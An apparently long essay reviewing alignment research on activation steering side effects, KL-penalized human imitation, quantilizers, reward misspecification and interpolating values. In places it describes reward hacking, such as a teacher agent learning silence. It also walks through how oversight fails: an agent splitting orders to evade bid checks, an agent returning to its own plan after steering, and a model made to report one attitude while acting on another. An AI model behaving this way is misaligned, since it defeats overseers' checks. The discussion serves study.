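Even a vector that works may change other traits. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 67 behaviours in two Gemma 3 models and one Qwen2.5 model. Between 47 and 52 of the behaviours responded reliably to their own vector. On average, each of these vectors also changed 22 to 33 other behaviours, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Many vectors made the model either more elaborate or more terse, whatever else they did, and this pattern accounted for about 64 percent of the variation.

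Steering toward one trait can increase another without the reverse being true. In the smallest Gemma, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict such effects in general. Engineers sometimes check whether a new vector is safe by measuring its similarity to the vector for refusing harmful requests, but Ong and colleagues found that this similarity did not predict the effect on refusals.

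The harmful side effects of steering seem to outweigh the helpful ones. *SteeringSafety* (2025) examines 990 changes in safety-related measures that the steering was not meant to affect. Of these, 515 were harmful, 343 beneficial and 132 zero. The harmful changes also tended to be larger, and made up 84.3 percent of the sum of the squared changes.

Researchers have tried to reduce the damage by making the intervention more selective. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that a behaviour usually depends on a small part of the network, so adding a vector to the whole activation interferes with unrelated parts. They use the vector to find which components already contribute to the behaviour or oppose it, then make small permanent changes to the weights of those components alone. At equal performance on other tasks, this beat the best steering method by 17.2 percent on safety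 and 9.8 percent on truthfulness. However, the operator can no longer change the intervention's strength from one answer to the next.

The timing of steering also matters, at least for language models that write by denoising. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) tracked when different features of a text take shape. In one small model, half of the change associated with topic had happened after 2 percent of the steps, and half of the change associated with sentiment after 23 percent. In the 7-billion-parameter Dream, every feature they tracked took shape in the last quarter of the steps. Steering with constant strength is wasted on steps where the feature has already settled or hasn't begun to form, and it lowers the quality of the text, more so when several features are steered together. Concentrating the steering on the steps where each feature forms gave a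 better balance between control and quality in all four models they tested, which is roughly what one would expect from the theory of critical windows.

An operator can also try to predict the side effects before steering. Ong and colleagues used only ordinary text to learn how a change at one layer spreads to later layers and which behaviours it would affect there. When their method flagged a side effect as large, it was right 68 to 78 percent of the time about whether the behaviour would become stronger or weaker. Even with that error rate, the predictions are useful for deciding what to test.

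## What staying close to human behaviour guarantees

Steering vectors have side effects partly because the method doesn't limit how far the model's behaviour can move from anything a person would do. Researchers who work on games and driving have built such a limit into the goal. Their programs look for actions that score well, but lose points for departing from a model of human behaviour, and the blending strength sets how many points a given departure loses.

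### Playing to win, but like a person

A program that learns a game by playing against copies of itself can become very strong and still play in ways that people find hard to follow. This is a serious handicap when the program has to cooperate with people. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, addressed it with a method called *piKL*. A model trained on human games first estimates the probability τ(a) that a person would choose each action a. The program then picks its own probabilities π to maximise

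$$u(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

where u(π) is the expected score and λ is the price of departing from human play. For a single decision, the solution follows the formula behind geometric mixing, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives for language models trained on a reward: the program multiplies each τ(a) by $e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, where Q(a) is the value of action a, and rescales.

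Suppose people choose three moves 70, 25 and 5 percent of the time, and the moves are worth 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. At λ = 0.1, the program chooses them 40, 39 and 21 percent of the time. At λ = 0.01, it almost always plays the third. A move that people never make still has zero probability at any λ.

In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used a standard search procedure that already makes roughly this trade. Adding search to a model of strong amateur chess players raised its accuracy at predicting human moves from 53.2 to 54.3 percent. For professional Go players, accuracy rose from 57.8 to 58.5 percent. The models with search also won more than 85 percent of games against the same models without it. Search probably improved both strength and human-likeness because good players plan ahead and a pure imitator doesn't.

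Diplomacy is a harder test. Seven players compete for control of Europe. Only one can win outright, but players can hardly win without supporting one another's armies. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they must infer intentions from moves. Everyone moves at once, so the value of a move depends on what the others do. piKL therefore recalculates every player's probabilities many times and plays the average. At λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders as accurately as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5 percent in score and 6 percent in prediction accuracy.

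In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) added self-play training and tested the resulting agent, Diplodocus, in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people didn't know which player was the agent. An average player would score about 14 percent. The ranks below are among the 43 participants who played at least five games, and they are adjusted for the strength of the opponents.

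| Player | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High (trained closer to human play) | 27% | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 25% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| Agent trained to exploit a model of human play | 23% | 6 |
| Agent trained by self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The agents' scores have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. Its lead over the agent trained without human data is much clearer. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each said they would most like to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus.

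An agent that began by imitating humans drifted away from human play as it trained by self-play without a penalty.

The penalty hardly restrained Diplodocus when it chose its own moves. After the opening turn it used λ = 0.0001, and at that setting an advantage of a tenth of a percentage point in expected score multiplies a move's odds by about 22,000. But it modelled the other players as ranging from very human to fairly calculating, and it had learned the value of positions under that assumption. Its success is therefore better evidence that predicting people accurately helps than that acting like them does.

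### Half an hour of human driving

Traffic also depends on conventions, and a car trained only with copies of itself may learn different ones. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated drivers by self-play, with a reward for reaching a destination and a small penalty for departing from an imitation of human driving. That imitation was trained on only 30 minutes of recordings. They tested one car among replays of real traffic, in scenes from a set of 10,000 that it had not trained on.

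| Training | Reached destination | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.95% | 14.40% | 19.05% |
| Self-play only | 67.40% | 27.30% | 7.00% |
| Self-play with the human penalty | 76.30% | 14.65% | 9.25% |

The penalty nearly halved the collisions but also passed on some of the flaws in its reference data. Replaying the reconstructed human actions took cars off the road more than 12 percent of the time. Self-play corrected much of this, but a stronger penalty still made the cars leave the road more often.

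Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested the idea again with the equivalent of about 63 years of simulated driving and a reward that also counted collisions and leaving the road as failures. The car caused a collision in 2.1 percent of scenes without human data, and in 0.7 percent with an imitator trained on 30 minutes of human driving. A leading imitation model trained on 52 days of driving, with no self-play, caused collisions in 1.6 percent.

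The remaining collisions were also milder. Without the penalty, 23.3 percent of 213 collisions had an impact above 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0 percent of 62 collisions with it. With the penalty, the cars kept more distance, gave way at junctions and took an average of 64 time steps to finish a trip instead of 38.

The model trained on 52 days of driving behaved most like real traffic but caused more than twice as many collisions as the one trained by self-play with the penalty. It scored 0.755 on a standard measure of similarity to real traffic, compared with 0.725 for self-play with the penalty and 0.680 for self-play alone. On the 200 most difficult scenes, even the best cars caused collisions 2.1 to 2.8 percent of the time.

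Neither driving study tested its cars alongside live human drivers. The replayed cars follow their recorded paths whatever happens, so they cannot make room for the test car or react aggressively to it. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their cars among cars controlled by simple reactive programs, but it is still unknown how well the results carry over to real roads.

The driving penalties measure KL(τ‖π), the reverse of the divergence in piKL. Jacob and colleagues found that the direction made little practical difference in games, but it matters a great deal for safety guarantees, because penalizing KL(τ‖π) encourages human behaviour without ruling out actions no person would take. Suppose an agent behaves exactly like a person 99 percent of the time and does something no person would do the other 1 percent. KL(π‖τ) is then infinite, but KL(τ‖π) is only 0.01, because it averages over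 what people do.

### Limiting harm with a quantilizer

For piKL, Jacob and colleagues prove that the divergence from the human model is eventually at most D/λ, where D is an upper limit on the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this limit is 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at λ = 0.001. A divergence of 10 nats is enough to make an action that people take once in 22,000 decisions almost certain, even if that action is harmful.

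Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a stricter rule called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an agent that starts from a distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the best fraction q. With q = 0.01, the agent imitates a person in the best 1 percent of cases, as judged by the utility function.

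The guarantee follows in two lines. Let γ(a) be the human probability of action a. The quantilizer drops everything below the cut and scales up the rest by 1/q, so its own probability P(a) satisfies

$$P(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}$$

for every action. Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm that action a does. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

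A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the human level. If people cause a certain accident once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in 100. That worst case occurs when every harmful action ranks in the top 1 percent, for example because the utility function rewards a dangerous shortcut. If the ranking is unrelated to the harm, the rate stays at 1 in 10,000.

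The inequality holds for every possible c, so nobody has to define the harm. This makes it much more useful than *SDEdit*'s distance bound, which limits how far a picture moves but doesn't indicate whether the move makes it worse. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. A guarantee covering every kind of harm has to cap the probability of each action a at γ(a)/q. Expected utility is then highest when actions receive their maximum probability in order from the top of the ranking down, until the total reaches 1.

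A KL limit is a looser constraint than quantilization. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence from human behaviour of at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, and can raise the probability of a 1-in-10,000 accident to at most 1 percent. An agent constrained only by a KL limit of 4.6 nats can raise it to 57 percent, because KL divergence is an average over actions and the agent can concentrate its divergence on one of them.

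One of the guarantee's weak points is that it loosens with each step the agent quantilizes. Suppose a disaster takes three steps, each of which a person would take one time in 100, and the utility function ranks each step first. A person completes the sequence once in a million attempts, but an agent that quantilizes each step with q = 0.01 completes it every time. Ranking whole plans instead of single steps would again limit the agent to 100 times the human rate, but it requires a distribution over whole human plans.

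The human level of harm must also be very low, and someone has to know that it is. Being 95 percent confident that an accident happens less than once in 10,000 decisions takes about 30,000 recorded decisions without an accident. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason for some optimism. People may forget to list a possible failure when they write a reward, but they should remember the mistakes they often make themselves, so the failures they leave out would mostly be ones that people rarely cause. This is plausible for crashes but much less so for habits that people don't recognise as harmful.

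A comment in Forethought's newsletter describes training a quantilizer as an open problem. Drawing 100 actions from a model of human behaviour and taking the best approximates a quantilizer without training one. An action can be chosen only if it is among the 100, so the probability of choosing it is at most 100 times its probability under the model. This method requires 100 samples for every decision, and its guarantee is relative to the model rather than to actual human behaviour.

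### When the model of people is only an estimate

The difference between people and a model of them can remove most of the protection. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the KL divergence from the agent to people can be infinite even when training keeps the divergence from people to the imitator small and the penalty keeps the divergence from the agent to the imitator small. Suppose people never press a certain button and the imitator presses it once in 1,000 decisions. The divergence from people to the imitator is then only about 0.001 nats, and an agent that copies the imitator incurs no penalty even though it sometimes presses the button.

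So far the forbidden action is rare. The rest of the argument explains how it could become common, using an idealised imitator that considers every hypothesis about human behaviour that a computer program could express and gives more weight to shorter programs.

1. In an unprecedented situation, the imitator can't rule out much. "People carry on as usual" and "people carry on as usual until this event, then do something else" fit the existing records equally well.
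2. An agent trained on a reward can seek out one of these possibilities and adopt it permanently.
3. Behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward has a short description, however complicated the actions are, because "find whatever earns the most reward" is a short program.
4. An imitator that favours short programs is especially reluctant to dismiss such behaviour.

If adding the switch to a program takes n extra bits, the imitator assigns the new behaviour a probability of at least about 2⁻ⁿ once the event has happened. For n = 20, that is about one in a million. Switching then adds at most about 14 nats to the agent's divergence from the imitator, and this happens only once, however long the agent continues the new behaviour.

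More recordings of human behaviour help very little. They leave fewer simple events without precedent, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The conclusion also requires that near-maximal reward is dangerous, because the reward omits something people care about, and that the agent is capable enough to find behaviour that earns that reward.

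To test part of this, the team trained an agent to play a teacher in conversations with a student. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitator. The reward was how positive the student's replies were, as scored by a small classifier. The team held the divergence for a whole conversation to a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats because it had found the usual constant penalty hard to tune.

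The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. After a few silent turns, the imitator also assigned a high probability to more silence, so the agents used most of their budget early and little afterwards. The agent with a budget of 20 nats could reliably produce silence, while the one with 10 had only moderate success. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 88.7 percent of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 84.7 percent of the time.

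A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the imitator would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real people than from the imitator, as the theory predicts. Lengthening the conversations under the same total budget left silent turns about as frequent with 10 nats and made them more frequent with 20. An agent's behaviour can therefore change completely while its average divergence per token stays low.

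The experiment supports the premises about imitators and redirection, but not the third premise, since silence is simple whether or not it maximises a reward. The theory also concerns an imitator that no one can build. Cohen and colleagues reply that this imitator represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about systems that come closer to it. The warning seems fair, but one toy task with a 2024 model is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

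A quantilizer would limit this failure better than a KL budget. If the imitator falls silent in one conversation in 22,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that ranks whole conversations would fall silent in at most one in 220. A limit on total variation distance would be worse than the KL penalty. It would allow an agent to move a fixed amount of probability to any action, including one that people never take, so it fails even with a perfect model of people.

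Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator instead. A *pessimistic* imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action 2 percent, 1 percent and zero, the imitator gives it zero. As long as the true description of human behaviour is in the set, the imitator never overestimates how likely people are to do something. The agent's divergence from people is then at most its divergence from the imitator, so a penalty that keeps the agent close to the imitator also keeps it close to people.

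The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. An earlier theorem shows that the probability of asking tends to zero over time. But no one knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. Training several models and taking the lowest probability might be a start. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe could occur, because all the models could miss the same possibility.

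### Extreme errors in the reward

Even with a perfect model of people, an agent may increase its measured reward without improving the true value of the outcome. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an outcome and X is the error. They find that whether a KL penalty leads an agent to increase V or only X depends heavily on how often extreme errors occur.

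A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose rewards above t have probability 1/t³ under human behaviour. An agent can raise that probability to 10/t and otherwise behave normally, which adds at least 10 to its average reward. The table shows how far this change moves the agent from human behaviour, both for this distribution and for a light-tailed one, where the probability of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ.

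| Threshold t | How often the agent exceeds it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | about 10 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | about 10 nats |

If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, the divergence from the reference policy needed for a given gain in average reward falls toward zero as the agent aims for rarer and more extreme rewards. Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed distribution, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. If the extreme rewards come from errors and true value is light-tailed, the average true value ends up no better than the reference policy's.

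"Catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieves nothing, which is not necessarily a disaster. The agent in the bottom row behaves normally 99,999 times out of 100,000. The remaining case may or may not be harmless, depending on what produces the extreme reward.

The result is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. If true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, it grows without limit as the penalty is relaxed. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random texts with two open reward models, and 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model with the larger one. The rewards looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. A model that gave the best of these texts as 1 percent of its answers would increase its KL divergence by 13.35 nats but raise its average reward by less than 0.03.

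The theorem shows only that bad policies with a low divergence exist, and ordinary training may not find them. A reward with an upper limit also rules them out. But light-tailed errors are not enough for the guarantee, which also requires the errors to be independent of true quality. Real reward models seem to violate this condition. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors are large for mediocre answers and zero for very good and very bad ones. Every error is light-tailed and averages zero, yet selecting for the highest reward selects mediocre answers whose errors happen to raise their reward. They suspect a similar dependence explains why true quality fell in an earlier study as training pushed the reward higher.

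Capping the reward can also create a new error. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so extreme losses can occur, but a trading program whose reward stops falling at a fixed loss is not penalized any further for a much larger one.

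## Whether values can be interpolated

A limit on how far a system departs from human behaviour constrains what it does, whatever it values. Blending would be more useful for alignment if it could also move the system's values part of the way toward better ones, but "values" can mean several things. With privacy, for example, a model might write about it in a respectful *style*, or make a single *choice* to keep a friend's secret. It has a *disposition* to protect privacy if it does so reliably across many situations, including unfamiliar ones. Privacy is one of its *goals* if it plans to keep people's information safe and looks for another way when the first plan fails.

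### The case for extending the method

The generality of the mathematics is one reason for optimism. The theory of critical windows by Li and colleagues covers both image diffusion models and language models. If it describes both a change of animal in a photograph and a change of subject in a story, it could well apply to moral content too.

There is also direct evidence that moral content varies smoothly inside language models. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used a psychological theory that divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they computed a steering vector from about 200 short scenarios, then added it at different strengths to 14 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, answers to a moral questionnaire changed almost linearly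 with steering strength. Steering in the opposite direction reduced the concern.

The same vectors shifted answers about personal values and political ideology in the directions that moral psychology predicts, and modest steering preserved the models' general abilities. The structure also seems to come from ordinary text, since in all seven models without chat training, the vectors separated Reddit posts that people had labelled with each concern from a non-moral baseline. A model may therefore already contain much of what is needed to denoise moral content.

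The straight lines are partly a result of selection, because the team chose which layer to steer in each model based on how well the answers responded. Chat training also changed how strongly models responded to the same relative push, more than tripling the response in the smaller Llama model but making the Qwen models two to four times less responsive. Even so, the response was smooth in 68 of 70 cases, which is hard to dismiss.

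To get from results like these to a general method for aligning values, one needs five premises:

1. Noise or mixing removes the unwanted part of an output before the wanted part.
2. The references contain an acceptable version of whatever the system is attempting.
3. What lies between two acceptable outputs is also acceptable, or the denoiser restores it.
4. The measure of similarity tracks what matters morally.
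5. Correcting each output corrects the policy that produces the outputs.

A copilot that helps land a spacecraft comes close to meeting all five conditions, which are harder to meet in moral cases. A little noise hides the pilot's clumsiness before it hides where the pilot is trying to go. Skilled pilots have landed in most of the places a person might aim for, and the denoiser moves a command toward a cluster of good ones. Similar thrusts have similar effects, and a series of corrected commands produces a corrected flight.

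### When one word carries the lie

Suppose a garage reports that "the brakes have all been inspected" when in fact "the brakes have not been inspected". A program that masks a tenth of the words has a one-in-ten chance of removing "all", the word that makes the report false. Dozens of words indicate the report's topic, so the topic will almost certainly survive. The lie is therefore easier to remove than the topic, as the argument requires.

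But noising can erase an honest "not" as easily as a dishonest "all". The rest of the sentence doesn't show which word is true, so if most garages in the reference data did the work, the denoiser will tend to fill either blank with "all" and turn an honest report into a lie.

The copilot avoids this problem by adding noise only to the pilot's command and leaving the craft's position exact. A text denoiser could similarly receive the garage's inspection log along with the noised draft. This should help with lies about recorded facts, but it would help much less with lies about anything unrecorded, such as the model's reason for recommending a repair.

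A planned lie is also harder to remove than a slip, because a claim repeated in ten sentences survives more noise than one that depends on a single word.

### Cases without a precedent

Suppose a hospital asks a model to draft rules on who may see data from a new kind of brain implant. If the references contain nothing similar, a denoiser will pull the draft toward the closest familiar case, perhaps the rules for heart monitors. This could improve the wording but remove the provisions the new device needs.

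Models can sometimes produce intermediate examples that their reference data lacks. *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations* (2024) describes diffusion models trained only on faces that were clearly smiling or clearly not smiling. With a suitable sampling procedure, the models generated faces with slight smiles.

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, ran a closer test for values. They wrote requests that set two of ten values against each other. A request for instructions on knocking down a wasp nest, for example, sets helpfulness against harmlessness. For each pair of values, they found the direction in a model's activations that best predicted which one the answer would favour. They then gave every value a position on a shared axis, so that the gap between two values predicts how a conflict between them will go. If harmlessness sits 0.7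 above helpfulness and honesty sits 0.4 above helpfulness, harmlessness should sit 0.3 above honesty, even if no request set those two against each other.

They tested this by steering a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight pairs, each time using a direction computed without that pair's own examples. The answers shifted the intended way on all eight. On a judge's scale from −100 to 100, answers steered one way differed from answers steered the other way by an average of 42.8 points. The average difference was 59.0 points with directions fitted to the pair itself and 3.2 points with random directions.

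The method was unreliable when there were few precedents. In one version of the data, only one conflict linked privacy to the other values. The predicted order of honesty and privacy was then backwards in 88 percent of resampled datasets for a larger Qwen model, so an operator who relied on it would push the model in the wrong direction. More examples of conflicts between protective values helped, but many connections didn't guarantee a correct prediction.

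### When the average of two good answers is bad

The average of two safe courses can be unsafe. A driver can avoid a fallen tree by swerving left or right, but steering midway between the two would hit it.

*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) analysed this problem for machines that a person and a program steer together. The usual method, *linear blending*, takes a weighted average of the person's command and the program's.

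Trautman proved that if the person or the program has more than one plausible course, linear blending is in general not the best compromise between safety, efficiency and agreement with the person. It can also combine two safe inputs into an unsafe one. For example, if the tree occupies the space from −1 to 1, and the person steers toward −1.8 while the program steers toward 2, equal weights give 0.1, which hits the tree. Shifting most of the weight to the program overrides the person's safe decision, and shifting it to the person gives them hardly any help.

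Trautman's alternative keeps all of the program's safe routes under consideration and weighs each by how well it agrees with the person. If route i leads to $\mu_i$ and the program gives it probability $\beta_i$, its weight is proportional to

$$\beta_i\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(h-\mu_i)^2}{2(\gamma+\Sigma)}\right)$$

where h is the person's course, Σ is the variance of each route and γ sets how closely the program must follow the person. Suppose the program gives 60 percent to the route at 2 and 40 percent to one at −2, and γ + Σ is 1. The left-hand route then outweighs the right-hand one by about 900 to 1. The machine still ends up with an average, but of two courses on the same side of the tree.

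A simpler remedy is to keep linear blending and add a rule that ignores unsafe commands. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) describes a startled driver who looks up from a phone and jerks the wheel toward oncoming traffic. The rule would prevent a crash, but it would also stop the car from merging into heavy traffic when the driver has spotted a gap and the program can't find a route it rates as safe enough. These are thought experiments, and the 2015 analysis included no trials either. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) cites a later use of Trautman's approach for wheelchairs and notes that shared control still often begins with linear blending.

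With a perfect denoiser, partial noising should avoid the tree, because the denoiser returns every command to a cluster of good ones. Trained denoisers are less reliable. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024), Aithal, Maini and colleagues trained a diffusion model on numbers tightly clustered around 1, 2 and 3, then drew 100 million samples. Some fell in the gaps between clusters, where there was no training data. When the team moved the last cluster from 3 to 4, fewer samples landed in the wider gap.

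Samples land in the gaps between clusters because the neural network learns a smoothed version of the score, the direction in which the denoiser moves a sample. Halfway between two clusters, the true score switches abruptly from pointing at one to pointing at the other. The learned score changes gradually, which leaves a region where it moves samples too weakly toward either cluster. When Aithal and colleagues denoised with the true score instead, no samples landed in the gaps.

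The same thing happens with images. In one set of training images, each shape appeared at most once, yet about 5 percent of the generated images contained two of the same shape. A model trained on photographs of hands produced some with extra or missing fingers. These images can look sharp, rather than like blurred averages of their neighbours. For the shapes, the team found that this is because the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation. An unacceptable compromise between two moral positions might likewise read as fluent, confident prose.

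Aithal and colleagues could catch many of these errors because, when a sample is heading for a gap, the model's prediction of the finished sample keeps changing late in denoising. For the clustered numbers, a filter based on this removed 95 percent of the bad samples and kept 98 percent of the good ones. For hands, it removed 80 percent and kept 81 percent. In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) confirmed that smoother scores put more samples in the gaps. Their change to training reduced such errors by at most about a quarter.

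Smoothing also has benefits. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, argues that it may explain how these models create new samples instead of copying their training data. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that some results between clusters are desirable. Filling a gap in the data can produce a slight smile or a sixth finger, and telling which is acceptable requires knowledge of faces and hands.

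Interpolation inside language models has a similar problem. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) studied a Llama model answering questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The model's activations for the seven days form a ring. When the researchers moved an activation from one day to another in a straight line across the ring, the model's answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. When they moved it along the ring, the answer went through the days in order.

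In an example from *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model had inferred that some numbers came from a normal distribution with mean 300. Steering it halfway along a straight line toward its state for a mean of 700 gave the expected mean of 500 but far too wide a spread. Following the curve of the model's own states kept the spread about right.

Interpolating along a curve works if one knows which points belong on it. Everyone agrees on the order of the weekdays, but it is much less clear what lies between loyalty and fairness. Suppose one good doctor would tell a patient about a grave diagnosis immediately, and another would wait until the family arrives. Hinting at the diagnosis by telephone falls between these two approaches but is worse than either.

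*Creative Collision* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) reports a small experiment in mixing moral tones. Sahoo and Shenk computed steering vectors from scenes in films by Steven Spielberg and Martin Scorsese, which they describe as redemptive and morally dark, respectively. They mixed the vectors in different proportions and had a model write 50 short scenes at each setting. A classifier scored the scenes from 1 (optimistic) to −1 (dark). The darkest average was about −0.38, at 25 percent Scorsese, while pure Scorsese scored about zero. This is weak evidence, because the scores varied a lot and a classifier that rates pure Scorsese as neutral may not measure moral tone well, but it doesn't support the idea that moral tone changes steadily with the mix.

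### Similar steps, different aims

A plan to deliver meals and a plan to burgle houses could both start with a list of elderly people on a street who live alone and the hours when they are at home. A similarity measure based on the plans' steps would rate the two as similar. A denoiser trained on the work of charities might even make the burglar's plan better organised.

Activations could be more informative than wording because they reflect context, but they also contain misleading shortcuts. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in two games, where the player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for a reward and risks a loss by going too far. Some of the steering vectors came from instructions such as "Flip as many cards as possible". These vectors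 made the models take more risks, but only 32 percent of the effect remained after the team removed surface features, mainly cues about quantity. Much of the apparent risk-seeking was a preference for larger numbers. Removing these features may also have removed some real risk-seeking, since taking a risk in the card game means turning over more cards.

The shared axis found by Che and Wu has a similar weakness. In 86 percent of comparisons, a direction computed for one conflict moved the answers to a different conflict by more than 10 points. The axis fits conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy well, but in two of the models it captured almost nothing of the conflict between fairness and privacy. It may therefore mostly measure how readily the model goes along with the user. This trait is morally relevant, and it is more than a tendency to refuse, because the axis kept most of its predictive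 power when the researchers removed a direction for refusals. But a model could move a long way along this axis without getting any better at weighing fairness against privacy.

### Correcting outputs one at a time

Suppose an agent that buys supplies for a city wants to favour a particular company. Orders above a certain value require competing bids, so it places twenty orders just below that value. If 5 percent of honest orders are about this size, each one looks ordinary, and a denoiser given only one order has no basis for changing it. Twenty independent honest orders would all be this size only about once in 10²⁶ sequences, so the misconduct is detectable only when the orders are examined together.

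One could correct whole projects instead, much as ranking whole plans strengthens a quantilizer. This requires recordings of whole projects, which are scarcer and far more varied than recordings of single orders. One could also train the system on its corrected outputs. Tang and colleagues did this with their steered robot, which then performed better without steering, but their tasks were short and success was easy to judge.

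An intervention can also change a model's output without changing the computation behind it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a test for this. The researchers trained language models to track a changing state in writing, then edited the internal representation of one step without changing the visible text. For example, the edit might change a running total from 3 to 5 internally, just before the instruction to add 2. If the model continues with 7, it is computing from the edited value. The models did continue from the edited state, and their answers changed correctly when the next operation changed. The paper warns that other kinds of steering may only bias the model toward a particular output. A correction of that kind might not carry over to the next step.

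Tests on agents often stop too early to detect this. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) reviews work in which steering changed an agent's choice of tool, and the agent then filled in the new tool's arguments in the right format. The high accuracy came from single-turn menus. An agent with its own aim could choose the approved tool on one turn and return to its original plan on the next.

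### Style, choices, dispositions and goals

The evidence for interpolation is strongest for style. Adding noise, mixing probabilities and applying steering vectors have all changed toxicity, sentiment or tone by adjustable amounts, though the change is sometimes abrupt.

There is also good evidence for single choices, including the eight value conflicts that Che and Wu steered. *BACH-V* (2026) describes a direct way to measure this, in which a program gives a model the same dilemma many times, changes the strength of steering along a value's direction, and records how often the model picks each option. The probability of each choice varies smoothly in such a test, but a model that keeps a secret half of the time doesn't give partial privacy to the person whose secret it reveals.

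The evidence is much weaker for dispositions. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that prompting models with a persona, such as one with strong self-control, changed how they described themselves but did not consistently change their behavior in tests of sycophancy and risk-taking. Kocielnik and colleagues looked for the same split between self-description and behavior under steering, by applying the same vectors while a model answered a questionnaire and while it played one of the games. The table shows the median effects as multiples of the typical variation among random vectors. The team counted effects above about 3.5 as real.

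| Source of the steering vector | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the task | 6.2 | 6.9 and 33.4 (two questionnaires) |
| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors made from descriptions of a personality changed only the models' self-reports. Vectors made from the models' choices changed their behaviour greatly, but kept only 7 percent of their effect in the other game. Neither kind seems to have changed a general disposition toward risk.

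The team also combined a vector for behaviour with an opposing vector for self-description, which could make a model report one attitude to risk and act on the opposite one. This worked in 69 to 89 percent of the combinations they tried, depending on the model.

These results weaken the best evidence that interpolation extends to values, because Yu and colleagues also measured answers to questionnaires. The two games tested risk-taking rather than morality, and moral vectors might influence behaviour more. But a smooth change in a model's answers about care or fairness is not enough to show that it will treat anyone differently. Lu and colleagues' study of the Assistant persona is better evidence that researchers can influence a disposition, since capping reduced harmful answers to many different prompts. They also describe a model's position on the Assistant axis as "somewhat fragile".

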